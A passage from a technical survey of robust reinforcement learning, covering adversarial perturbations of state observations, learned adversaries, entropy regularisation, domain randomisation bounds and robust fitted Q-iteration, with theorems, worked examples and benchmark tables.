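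Stackelberg formulations change the order of play so that a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it, as in Iyengar's reading of the robust value. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) derives a policy gradient method from this order, with an adversary that makes the environment progressively harder, and reports higher robustness than its baselines on two tasks. The double loop has the same order, since the adversary responds in full to each step of the agent. But *Oracles & Followers* (2022) proves that reinforcement learning by the leader can diverge when the follower immediately gives its best response, so the double loop's convergence depends on the linear-quadratic structure as well as the order of play.

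## Training against perturbed observations

The adversaries in the previous section pushed the robot. An adversary can instead falsify what the robot senses, much as a faulty GPS receiver does when it misreports a car's position by a few metres. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized this problem, proved a theorem about it and introduced a training method that later papers use as a baseline. They are a different group from the Zhang, Hu and Başar of the double loop.

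### The state-adversarial decision process

The model extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set $B(s)$ of states that the adversary may show the agent in place of the true state $s$. In the experiments, $B(s)$ contains every state whose coordinates each differ from those of $s$ by at most a budget $\epsilon$. The agent chooses its action based on the state it is shown, but the reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state.

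If the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary decision problem of its own. Its action is the state it shows, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. The policy's worst-case value therefore satisfies a Bellman equation:

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\right]$$

Zhang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to this value, so with few enough states, one can compute exactly how badly a given policy can do.

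None of the results in this section covers changed dynamics. The adversary can only make the agent take an action in one state that it would normally take in a nearby one, so the next state is always one that some action could have produced. A robot with a heavier torso may move in ways that no action could have moved the lighter one. Zhang and colleagues write that the robust decision processes of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui are better suited to changes in mass or length.

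### Why there may be no best policy

Finding a good policy is much harder than evaluating one, because the agent's choice at one observation applies in every true state that the adversary can disguise as that observation. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has three states and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "move" takes it from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 to 1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 and 1 for each step it stays in state 2 or 3. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show any state in place of any other.

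| Policy | Worst-case value from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the first row earns 100 from every state when it observes the true state, but false observations can make it choose the wrong action every time. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3 despite the adversary, a policy must choose to stay whatever it observes. It then earns nothing from state 1, where choosing the action by coin toss earns 50. So no stationary policy, meaning one that bases its action only on the current observation, is best from every state against the adversary.

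In an ordinary decision process, a single policy is always the best from every starting state, and it need not randomise. When an adversary perturbs the observations, the best policy may have to randomise and can differ from one starting state to another. If the starting state is fixed and there are finitely many states and actions, a best stationary policy still exists, because the worst-case value varies continuously with the policy's probabilities and so reaches a maximum.

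Policies with memory can do better than policies without it. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a small grid with a target and some traps and computed the optimal policy in a table, without a neural network. An adversary that could only misreport the agent's position as a neighbouring cell still made the agent run into a trap repeatedly, so the weakness does not come from neural networks alone. They then held this adversary fixed and used a planning program to find a controller with eight memory states, which earned nearly the full reward. The experiment leaves open how the controller would fare against an adversary that adapts to it.

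### A bound on the lost value

The main theorem of the 2020 paper limits how much an adversary can cost a given policy:

$$\max_{s}\left\{V^{\pi}(s)-\tilde V^{\pi}(s)\right\}\le\alpha\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]\max|R|$$

$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total-variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at the true state and at the state shown. If false observations hardly change what the agent does, they cannot reduce its expected return much. The theorem assumes that the adversary's choice depends only on the current state and does not change over time. It compares a policy's return under attack with the same policy's return without attack, so it does not bound how far the policy is from optimal. The coin-tossing policy has a distance of zero and loses nothing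 under attack, although it earns only half of what an undisturbed agent can.

With $\gamma=0.99$, the constant is 19,802 times the largest reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no loss can exceed 100, so the bound is vacuous unless the distance stays below about 0.5% in every state. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 200 and the threshold is about 1%. For a policy that adds Gaussian noise to its actions, a distance of 1% means the average action shifts by 2.5% of the noise's standard deviation.

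The constant in the bound is close to the best possible. Consider a robot that earns 1 per step while it stands and nothing after a fall. Without perturbation it never takes a fatal action, and under attack it takes one with probability 0.001 per step. Its value then drops from 100 to about 91, a loss of about 9, while the theorem allows a loss of 19.8. If that probability is 0.01, the value drops to about 50. A small chance of error at each step can ruin a long task, and a bound that holds for every environment has to allow for this.

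### From the theorem to a training penalty

The theorem suggests training a policy to act alike at neighbouring observations. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues first replace the total-variation distance with the KL divergence, which limits it from above and has a simple formula for Gaussian policies. If the network outputs an average action $\mu(s)$ and the noise has a covariance $\Sigma$ that does not depend on the state, the penalty is

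$$\frac12\sum_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

where the sum runs over the states visited in training. They multiply it by a weight and add it to the usual PPO loss.

Computing the inner maximum is the hard part. Ordinary gradient ascent cannot start from the true state, because the gradient is zero there. One solution is to add random noise to the gradient steps, which finds a bad perturbation but perhaps not the worst one. The other is to use a convex relaxation, which replaces each nonlinear unit of the network with linear upper and lower bounds. This gives an upper bound on the maximum over all of $B(s)$, and an efficient relaxation takes only a constant factor more computation than evaluating the network.

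Training loses much of the theorem's guarantee. The theorem depends on the largest distance over all states, but the penalty adds up distances only over visited states. A policy that is steady in 999 states and changes completely in one has a small average distance but a maximum distance of 1. An attack may also drive the agent into states it never visited in training. The weight on the penalty is a tuning parameter, chosen from six values between 0.003 and 1, and nothing in the procedure forces the distance below half a per cent, where the theorem's bound becomes informative.

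The way agents are tested can remove even this connection. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested PPO agents without action noise, which made their policies deterministic. The distance between two deterministic policies is 1 whenever their actions differ at all, so the bound is vacuous for those agents.

For DQN, which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest, the distance is also either 0 or 1. The penalty here pushes the estimate for the chosen action above the others throughout $B(s)$. The convex relaxation can then prove for individual video frames that no permitted perturbation changes the action. Zhang and colleagues proved this for every frame of their test games in Atari Pong, which guarantees the score in those games. They proved it for 98.4% of frames in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. The percentages for these two games do not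 limit the loss in score, since a single changed action can lead to frames that nobody has checked. Zhang and colleagues considered a certified return impossible for most tasks, though policy smoothing, covered in a later section, provides one by adding noise to the observations.

### Scores before and after attack

The 2020 experiments on simulated robots used five attacks, two of them new. One new attack looks for the observation that changes the action most. The other trains a separate network to estimate the value of actions, then looks for the observation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. Each cell below gives the average return without attack, then the lowest average return under any of the five attacks. Humanoid is a simulated human body, and each observation of it consists of 376 numbers.

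| Task | Ordinary PPO | Penalty, noisy gradient | Penalty, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 / 734 | 3523 / 1403 | 3704 / 1224 |
| Walker2d | 4620 / 914 | 4912 / 2468 | 4487 / 2076 |
| Humanoid | 5271 / 884 | 6624 / 6074 | 6401 / 4690 |

The penalty clearly helped against these attacks, and on Humanoid it also raised the return without any attack. The convex relaxation is the more rigorous way to compute the penalty, but it did worse under attack on all three tasks, perhaps because its upper bounds are loose. Training on attacked observations instead failed badly. With attacks on half the training steps, the Hopper agent got a return of 174 even when tested without an attack.

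The difference was larger on Atari games. Changing each pixel's brightness by at most 1/255 reduced an ordinary DQN agent's Pong score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum. An agent trained with the penalty and convex relaxation still scored 21 under attack. In Freeway, the attack reduced the ordinary agent's score from 34 to 0, while the regularised agent scored 30 with or without it.

### Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

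The attacks of 2020 choose each perturbation without planning ahead. But the worst adversary solves a sequential decision problem, and in 2021 Zhang and colleagues trained a network to solve it using PPO. The attacker needs no access to the agent's network, since it treats the agent as part of the environment. The learned adversary made the ordinary HalfCheetah agent run backwards, for a return of −660, whereas earlier attacks had mostly brought it to a halt, for a return of 489.

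Learning an adversary gets harder as the number of observed values grows, because the adversary has to choose a change to each of them. Sun and colleagues split the task between a "director" and an "actor". The director, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the direction in which to push the agent's action. The actor uses the agent's own network to compute the observation that pushes the action furthest in that direction. The split matters most for Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 observed values. The table shows PPO agents trained with the smoothness penalty. Sun and colleagues report the same scores for the older attacks as the 2021 paper does, so the columns are comparable.

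| Task | No attack | Strongest earlier attack | Learned adversary | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3705 | 1130 | 1076 | 856 |
| Walker2d | 4487 | 3668 | 2908 | 1042 |
| HalfCheetah | 3632 | 3283 | 3028 | 2512 |
| Ant | 4292 | 3412 | 2511 | −1296 |

The budget $\epsilon$ is the same throughout each row. The Ant agent kept four fifths of its return under the strongest earlier attack, but its return fell below zero under an attack designed later. Reporting 3412 as its worst-case return would have overstated it by at least 4,700 points.

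The 2021 paper also trains agents against learned adversaries, alternating one update of the agent's network with one of the adversary's, much as Pinto and colleagues did with adversaries that apply forces. The best version gives the agent a memory and keeps the smoothness penalty. On Ant, it earned a reward of 5359 without an attack and 3765 under the learned adversary, but only 220 under the director and actor attack. Sun and colleagues then trained agents against their own attacker, which raised the reward under the director and actor attack to 2986.

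Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director, combined with an exact actor, yields a worst-case adversary. The proof applies to the exact solution, but the director in the experiments was a network trained for a limited time. On Hopper, their robustly trained agent earned 2521 against this attack and 1529 against the older learned adversary, so the new attack missed the worst case by at least 992 points. None of these experiments measures how far the lowest attacked score lies above the robust value.

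### Does robustness cost performance?

The evidence on whether the penalty lowers unattacked return has been mixed from the start. It raised the return on Humanoid, but in the 2021 experiments the regularised HalfCheetah agent earned 3632 without attack, while the ordinary agent earned 7117. The three-state example proves that unattacked return and robustness can conflict, since the best ordinary policy there has zero value under attack.

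Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* that such examples are exceptional. They assume that the adversary may only show states in which the optimal action is the same as in the true state. The 2024 conference version, which this paper extends, stated this condition as a consistency assumption. Under this condition, the ordinary optimal policy, which is stationary and deterministic, is also the best policy under attack from every state. It still takes an optimal action whatever the adversary shows, so it earns as much as it would without an attack, and no policy can earn more than that under attack. The three-state example breaks the condition because the adversary can show state 1, where moving is best, when staying is best in the true state.

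The dispute is therefore about how often the condition holds. Li and colleagues prove that it can fail only within $\epsilon$ of a state where two actions tie or the optimal action changes at a discontinuity in the values. They estimate the volume of this region at roughly $\epsilon^d$ for $d$ state variables, which is right if those states are isolated points. But if values are continuous and the best action differs between neighboring regions, a surface of ties separates the regions, and the layer within $\epsilon$ of that surface has a volume proportional to $\epsilon$. With four variables and $\epsilon=0.01$, the volume is about one part in a hundred rather than one in a hundred million.

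Volume may also be the wrong measure. If a controller balances a pole and can only push left or right, the tie surface passes through the upright position, which is where a good controller keeps the pole. The theory also assumes finitely many actions, but a robot's motor commands are continuous, and the best command usually changes at least slightly with the state. For the one-variable linear system in the previous section, the best action is different in every state, so the condition would forbid any perturbation.

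If the ordinary optimum is robust, the fragility of ordinary networks needs an explanation. Li and colleagues point to the way training measures error. They construct a problem in which a value estimate can have a small average error and choose well in almost every state, yet nearly every state is within $\epsilon$ of one where it chooses wrongly. A small maximum error rules this out. They therefore train DQN on a substitute for the maximum error instead of the average, and on four Atari games the agents scored about the same with and without an attack of ten gradient steps. That attack is weaker than a learned one. In Sun and colleagues' tests on ordinary DQN agents in RoadRunner, the best older attack reduced the score from 46,278 to 5,765, and the learned director and actor reduced it to zero.

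Li and colleagues also prove that repeated robust updates bring the values close to the optimum in a smooth environment, under the same condition. The remaining error is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(L_r+\gamma C L_P\right)$$

where $L_r$ and $L_P$ measure how sharply rewards and transitions change with the state, and $C$ is at least the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards up to 1, both smoothness constants equal to 1 and $C=100$, this comes to $19{,}800\,\epsilon$. For $\epsilon=1/255$ the limit is 78 on a scale of 100. The theorem concerns exact updates of a value function, so it does not apply to the trained networks.

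*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025), by Li, Lv and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, examines why the conflict persists in practice. It compares ordinary policy optimisation with training against the strongest adversary. It proves that the adversarial version approaches a stationary policy, where small changes to the parameters bring no first-order improvement. After $K$ updates, the average squared gradient is at most the sum of a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ and a term proportional to the adversary's error, which does not shrink with more training. The proof assumes smooth gradients with limited noise and an adversary whose optimisation problem is locally strongly convex. Even under these assumptions, the result does not guarantee a globally optimal policy.

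They attribute this to the strongest adversary, which sharply lowers the training objective for fragile policies and so leaves regions of low value between the robust ones. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training from about a third of the starting policies ended at a poor solution. They also prove that two parts of the set of robust policies can be connected only at a single point, so a gradient method would have to pass exactly through that point to get from one part to the other.

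Their remedy replaces the strongest adversary with one that changes the action probabilities as much as possible, and mixes in the ordinary objective. The 2020 penalty limits this same change in action probabilities. The table gives the return without attack, then the lowest return under six attacks, including both learned ones.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Strongest adversary | Milder adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
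| Hopper | 3081 / 79 | 2101 / 1001 | 3684 / 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 / 336 | 2095 / 1270 | 4732 / 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 / −213 | 1412 / 1079 | 4837 / 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 / −3107 | 1709 / 1648 | 5024 / 2825 |

Training against the strongest adversary reduced the unattacked return by between 32% and 72%. Training against the milder adversary gave better results on both measures in all four tasks, so robustness, at least against these attacks, did not require such low returns. This supports the view that much of the conflict between robustness and unattacked return comes from the optimiser. But the agents trained against the milder adversary still lost between 34% and 64% of their return under attack, whereas the optimal policy in the theory loses nothing. The theorem does not cover tasks with continuous actions, such as these, so the remaining loss could come from imperfect training or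 from a real conflict between the two goals.

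## Bounds proved later for entropy regularisation and domain randomisation

Some popular training methods use no adversary but still produce policies that cope with changed conditions. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly. Domain randomisation trains the policy in many simulators with different physical parameters. Engineers used both methods because they worked, and theorists later tried to prove what kind of robustness they provide.

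### A bonus for randomness

The entropy of a distribution over actions measures how spread out it is. It is zero when one action is certain and $\log A$ when all $A$ actions are equally likely. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy and the temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The usual argument for its robustness is that a policy trained without the bonus always pushes a puck to its goal along the same route, and fails if someone blocks that route. A policy trained with the bonus uses many routes, and some of them stay open.

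Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, set out to prove this. They begin with an adversary that changes the rewards from $r$ to $\tilde r$. With $\alpha=1$, the adversary may choose any $\tilde r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(r(s_t,a)-\tilde r(s_t,a)\big)\right]\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is its budget. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the inner sum.

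The main step of the proof is a piece of convex duality. Write $\Delta=r-\tilde r$ for what the adversary takes away. A Lagrange multiplier moves the constraint into the objective, and in each state the adversary then minimises

$$-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,\Delta(a)+\log\sum_a e^{\Delta(a)}$$

The derivative vanishes when $e^{\Delta(a)}$, divided by its sum over all actions, equals $\pi(a\mid s)$. The minimum is then exactly the entropy of the policy. The bonus therefore does the work of the inner minimisation, with no second network to train. Subtracting the budget that the multiplier added gives

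$$\min_{\tilde r}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]=J(\pi)-\varepsilon$$

The published theorem requires $\varepsilon > 0$ but omits $\varepsilon$ from the right-hand side, so the equation is correct only for $\varepsilon = 0$. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) include both the budget and the temperature, and note that earlier versions omitted one or the other.

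The equation holds for every policy that gives each action some probability, not just for the best one. Poor training lowers $J(\pi)$ but does not invalidate the guarantee, so anyone who can measure a policy's return and entropy can use the result as a certificate for that policy. The result gives no suboptimality bound for a trained network, because it does not show that training finds the policy with the highest $J$.

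### The reward set for two actions

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the theorem with a single decision between two actions that pay 2 and 1. With $\alpha=1$, the best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. If the adversary has no budget, it may change the rewards to any pair $(x,y)$ with

$$e^{2-x}+e^{1-y}\le 1$$

Both terms are positive, so $x$ must exceed 2 and $y$ must exceed 1. Every pair in the set therefore gives both actions a higher reward than the original pair does, which means the original pair is not in the set. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it was trained on.

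A budget of $\log 2$ changes the right-hand side to 2, which brings the original pair onto the edge of the set.

| Policy | Expected original reward | Worst case, budget $\log 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Maximum-entropy policy | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Toss a coin | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The adversary does the most damage to the maximum-entropy policy by giving both actions a reward of 1.62. It can do more damage to the policy that always takes the first action, by lowering that action's reward towards 1.31 while raising the other's without limit.

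The adversary must raise one reward to lower another, so the set includes the pair (1.5, 2.05) but not (1.9, 0.9), even though (1.9, 0.9) is closer to the original. Increasing the budget by 0.1 would include (1.9, 0.9) but also lower every guarantee by 0.1.

The choice of budget also explains a disagreement about the effect of temperature. Eysenbach and Levine found that raising it shrinks the set. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, found that raising it enlarges the set, and that the set contains the training reward. They penalise the KL divergence from a uniform policy, which equals $\log A$ minus the entropy. The constant does not affect which policy is best, so the two papers describe the same policies, but their sets differ because the constant gives the adversary a budget of $\alpha\log A$, which grows with the temperature.

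In either version, the user chooses the temperature and the algorithm determines the shape of the set. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of reward functions, there is some reward whose maximum-entropy policy is the best robust policy for that set. But the reward in the proof is the logarithm of that policy's action probabilities, so constructing it requires already knowing the robust policy.

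The 2021 paper offers an approximation that searches for a reward whose set contains all the desired rewards. On ten problems with five actions and five possible reward functions each, it reached 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for choosing actions uniformly at random and 56% for optimising the lowest reward of each action.

### From rewards to dynamics

Environment shift concerns the dynamics, and here the theorem is weaker. It requires positive rewards, and it applies to a policy trained on a different, pessimistic reward:

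$$\bar r=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+\mathcal{H}[s'\mid s,a]$$

The proof takes the logarithm of the return under a changed model $\tilde p$ and rewrites that return as an average over trajectories from the nominal model $p$, weighted by the ratio $\tilde p/p$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the ratio becomes an added term, $\log\tilde p-\log p$. A change in the dynamics then acts like a change in the reward, and the duality argument applies again. It covers models with

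$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\log\sum_{a,s'}\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a)}\right]\le\varepsilon$$

and the resulting guarantee is

$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t r\Big]\ \ge\ T\exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)-\varepsilon\big)$$

The published version again omits $\varepsilon$, and without it the inequality can be false. Suppose an episode has one step, one possible next state and two actions that both pay 1. A policy that picks each action with equal probability earns 1 plus an entropy bonus of 0.69, but the published bound requires at least 2.

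With $\varepsilon$ restored, the bound becomes very weak for long tasks. If the dynamics are deterministic, the budget must be at least $T\log A$ for the set to contain even the nominal model. The guarantee then shrinks by a factor of $e^{\log A-\mathcal{H}}$ at every step. For a policy that chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, this factor is 1.12. If every step gives a reward of 1, the policy collects a total reward of 100 over 100 steps, but the theorem guarantees only 0.0015.

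The guarantee is useful only if the policy is almost completely random. The pessimistic reward produces such policies because its factor of $1/T$ makes it tiny compared with the entropy bonus. If the two actions give rewards of 2 and 1 at each of 100 steps, the best policy for $\bar r$ chooses the better action 50.2% of the time. Its total reward is about 150 out of a possible 200, and the theorem guarantees 141.

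### Deriving the penalty from the set

In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) work in the opposite direction, starting from an uncertainty set that the user chooses and deriving the penalty that makes ordinary planning robust to it. They describe the link that Eysenbach and Levine found between entropy and uncertain dynamics as weak and limited to specific uncertainty sets.

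If the rewards in each state may vary within a ball of radius $\alpha_r$, the robust value of a policy is exactly its ordinary value with $\alpha_r\lVert\pi_s\rVert$ subtracted at each step. Here $\lVert\pi_s\rVert$ is the Euclidean length of the vector of action probabilities, which is 1 for a deterministic policy and $1/\sqrt A$ for a uniform one, so this penalty also favours randomness. For transition probabilities that may vary within a ball of radius $\alpha_P$, the additional penalty is

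$$\gamma\,\alpha_P\,\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert\pi_s\rVert$$

where $v$ lists the values of all states. The penalty has to be recomputed as the values change, which makes it harder to use than an entropy bonus.

Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Ashlag and colleagues prove that no penalty computed only from the policy and the nominal dynamics can reproduce the robust return when transitions are uncertain. If the reward is zero everywhere, the return is zero under any dynamics, so the penalty must also be zero. Since such a penalty doesn't depend on the reward, it would have to be zero for every other reward too. No entropy bonus can therefore solve this robust problem exactly, though it may still give a lower bound.

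The equivalence speeds up computation. On a grid of 25 cells, Derman and colleagues computed the robust value of a fixed policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty and in 54.8 seconds by solving a minimisation at each step, with the same result. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalty and about 100 seconds without it. The gap would presumably be much smaller for the sets that Nilim and El Ghaoui studied, where the inner minimisation takes almost no computation.

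But the proofs only allow small radii. For the Bellman updates to converge, $\alpha_P$ must stay below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt S)$, which is 0.002 for 25 states and $\gamma=0.99$. The proof that the resulting policy is optimal requires a second limit, which Derman and colleagues write that they cannot interpret. This limit equals the smallest probability of moving from the state in question to any state. If one step can only reach neighbouring cells, that probability is zero, and the proof allows no uncertainty about the transitions.

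### How entropy regularisation does in tests

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments are more encouraging than their bound. In one, a simulated robot had to put a peg into a hole, and they searched for the displacement of the hole that most reduced each policy's performance. Policies trained with and without the entropy bonus both succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded, and beyond that both failed. In tests with changed masses, maximum-entropy training was at least competitive with two methods that train against an adversary, provided the temperature was high.

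These results support the informal argument about multiple routes, but they do not confirm the theorem about dynamics. The theorem requires positive rewards, and the standard pushing task has negative ones because it penalises the robot for its distance from the goal. The temperature on that task was also 0.01, not the 1 used in the analysis.

By that argument, the bonus will probably hurt where only one route works. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, show that the bonus can make training fail on control tasks that need precise actions, where algorithms without it succeed. Ashlag and colleagues reward variety in the states visited instead of the actions chosen. This helped against obstacles that block a whole path, but the advantage shrank when they estimated the policy's behaviour from fewer trial runs.

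### Training in many simulators

Domain randomisation began with images. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres without training on any real pictures, and they used it to guide a robot in grasping objects in clutter. Others randomise the dynamics, drawing new values for friction, damping and similar parameters in each training episode.

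Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved the first bounds for domain randomisation in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They are a different group from Chen, Chi and colleagues, who derived the tabular sample counts. Chen, Hu and colleagues assume that the real system is one of $M$ simulators, but that nobody knows which. Each training episode uses a simulator drawn uniformly at random, and the trained policy then runs on the real system for $H$ steps. The simulation-to-reality gap is the best policy's return on the real system minus the trained policy's return there.

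The bound compares the trained policy with one designed for the real system, which is a more demanding benchmark than the robust value. This benchmark is achievable only because the trained policy is allowed to have memory. Suppose that the left button moves a cart to a reward in one simulator, and the right button does so in another. A policy without memory can do no better on average than guess at every step, so its loss grows in proportion to $H$. A policy with memory can try one button and use the cart's movement to identify the simulator.

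Chen and colleagues assume that from any state some policy can reach any other state within $D$ steps on average, because an agent must be able to recover from a mistake to learn from it. A robot that cannot get up after a fall violates this assumption. They show that without the assumption the gap can be proportional to $H$, which is as bad as possible.

For finitely many simulators, the main bound is

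$$\text{Gap}=O\left(D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}\right)$$

The gap grows more slowly than $H$, so the average loss per step tends to zero as $H$ grows. Chen and colleagues also prove that the gap can be of order $\sqrt{DMH}$ for any policy, so the upper bound has the best possible dependence on $H$ up to a logarithmic factor. If every two simulators differ by at least $\delta$ somewhere in their transition probabilities, the gap grows only with powers of $\log H$, but that bound contains the factor $M^3/\delta^4$.

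The bound is informative only for very long runs. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap can never exceed $H$, so the bound tells us something new only when it is below $H$. If the unstated constant is 1 and $D$ is 10, that happens after about 1.7 million steps with 10 simulators and 2.6 billion with 100. A robot that acts 50 times per second would take about 9 hours to complete the first number of steps and 20 months to complete the second.

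### Average and worst case

One factor of $M$ in the bound comes from the difference between the average and the worst case. Domain randomisation maximises the average return over the $M$ simulators, but the real system is only one of them. The proof constructs a reference policy that explores, learns which simulator it is in and loses at most $C$ in each. The policy with the best average therefore also loses at most $C$ on average, but all of its loss may fall in one simulator, where it could reach $MC$.

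Suppose a robot gets only one attempt at a task. With a fast gait it earns 100 in nine simulators out of ten, but in the tenth it falls and earns nothing. With a slow gait it earns 85 in all of them. Domain randomisation chooses the fast gait for its average of 90, while a robust method chooses the slow one. *SPiDR* (2025) raises the same problem for safety limits, where a policy's expected cost may stay under the limit on average over the simulators but exceed it on the real system.

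With infinitely many simulators, the factor of $M$ becomes one over the probability that a random draw lands close to the real system. If each of five parameters must fall in a window a tenth as wide as its range, that probability is one in 100,000. Wider ranges are more likely to include the real system, but they also make draws close to it rarer, which weakens the bound.

### Replacing the ideal policy

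The bounds of Chen and colleagues apply to the best policy with memory for the randomised problem, and they assume that an oracle provides this policy. In practice, engineers train a recurrent network, and nothing shows that it comes close to that policy. The theory also assumes finitely many states and actions. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of a pole on a cart, notes that all the bounds on this gap known to its authors need a finite set of actions, which most robot control does not have.

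Linear systems with quadratic costs are an exception, and recent work on them also removes the oracle. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) gives an algorithm for finding a single controller with a low average cost over a sample of systems. The paper proves that every iteration keeps the systems stable and lowers the average cost. Under an additional condition on the gradient, the algorithm converges to the best such controller at a linear rate. The guarantee still concerns the average over the sampled systems, and the paper leaves finite-sample guarantees and nonlinear systems to future work.

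Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compare ways of using data from the real system, including domain randomisation, which optimises average performance, and robust control, which optimises the worst case. They prove that with a well-chosen sampling distribution, the excess cost of domain randomisation falls at the best possible rate as the amount of data grows. Trusting the estimated model achieves the same rate. With little data, robust control does better because it can stabilise a system that is known only roughly.

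Real data can also determine which simulators to train in. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) argues that the earlier bound grows steeply with the number of simulators partly because such data goes unused, and studies methods that fit the distribution over simulators to a recorded dataset. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reports that the 2025 paper proves this approach statistically consistent, which is an asymptotic guarantee. In practice, a little data may help a lot. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) cites a pendulum experiment in which 20 to 50 real episodes substantially improved an agent trained with randomisation.

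A robot experiment suggests that randomisation sometimes helps for reasons that have little to do with robustness. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that policies trained with and without randomisation did about equally well in simulation, and that varying motor strength had no clear benefit on the real machine. The most useful change was starting the bicycle at random velocities, which let the policy discover stable forward motion almost at once.

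## Robust fitted Q-iteration from offline data

Panaganti and colleagues designed robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI) around a finite-sample guarantee, proved the guarantee, and then trained a neural version on simulated robots. For entropy bonuses and domain randomisation, the method came before the theorem. RFQI learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded transitions with no further access to the environment.

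RFQI extends fitted Q-iteration (FQI), a standard offline method. Each record in the dataset contains a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$, a reward $r_i$ and the next state $s'_i$. FQI starts from $Q=0$ and repeatedly fits a new function to the targets $r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s'_i,a')$, so each round is one approximate Bellman update. A robust update needs the lowest expected next value across all models in the uncertainty set, but the records come only from the nominal model.

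### One number in place of a search over models

The uncertainty set is a total-variation ball of radius $\rho$ around the nominal model $P^o$. Panaganti and colleagues derive their reformulation from a general duality theorem, but for total variation a short argument gives the same result. Write $V$ for the value of the next state and $V_{\min}$ for the lowest value of any state. Pick a number $\eta$ above $V_{\min}$ and cap all values at $\eta$. Capping can only lower an expectation, and the capped values span a range of at most $\eta-V_{\min}$, so moving a share $\rho$ of the probability costs at most $\rho(\eta-V_{\min})$. For every model $P$ in the ball,

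$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[V]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{P^o}[\min(V,\eta)]-\rho\,(\eta-V_{\min})$$

The right-hand side involves only the nominal model and is a lower bound for every $\eta$. The worst-case adversary removes a share $\rho$ of probability, working down from the best outcomes, and gives it to the worst state. The bound is exact when $\eta$ is the value at which this removal stops.

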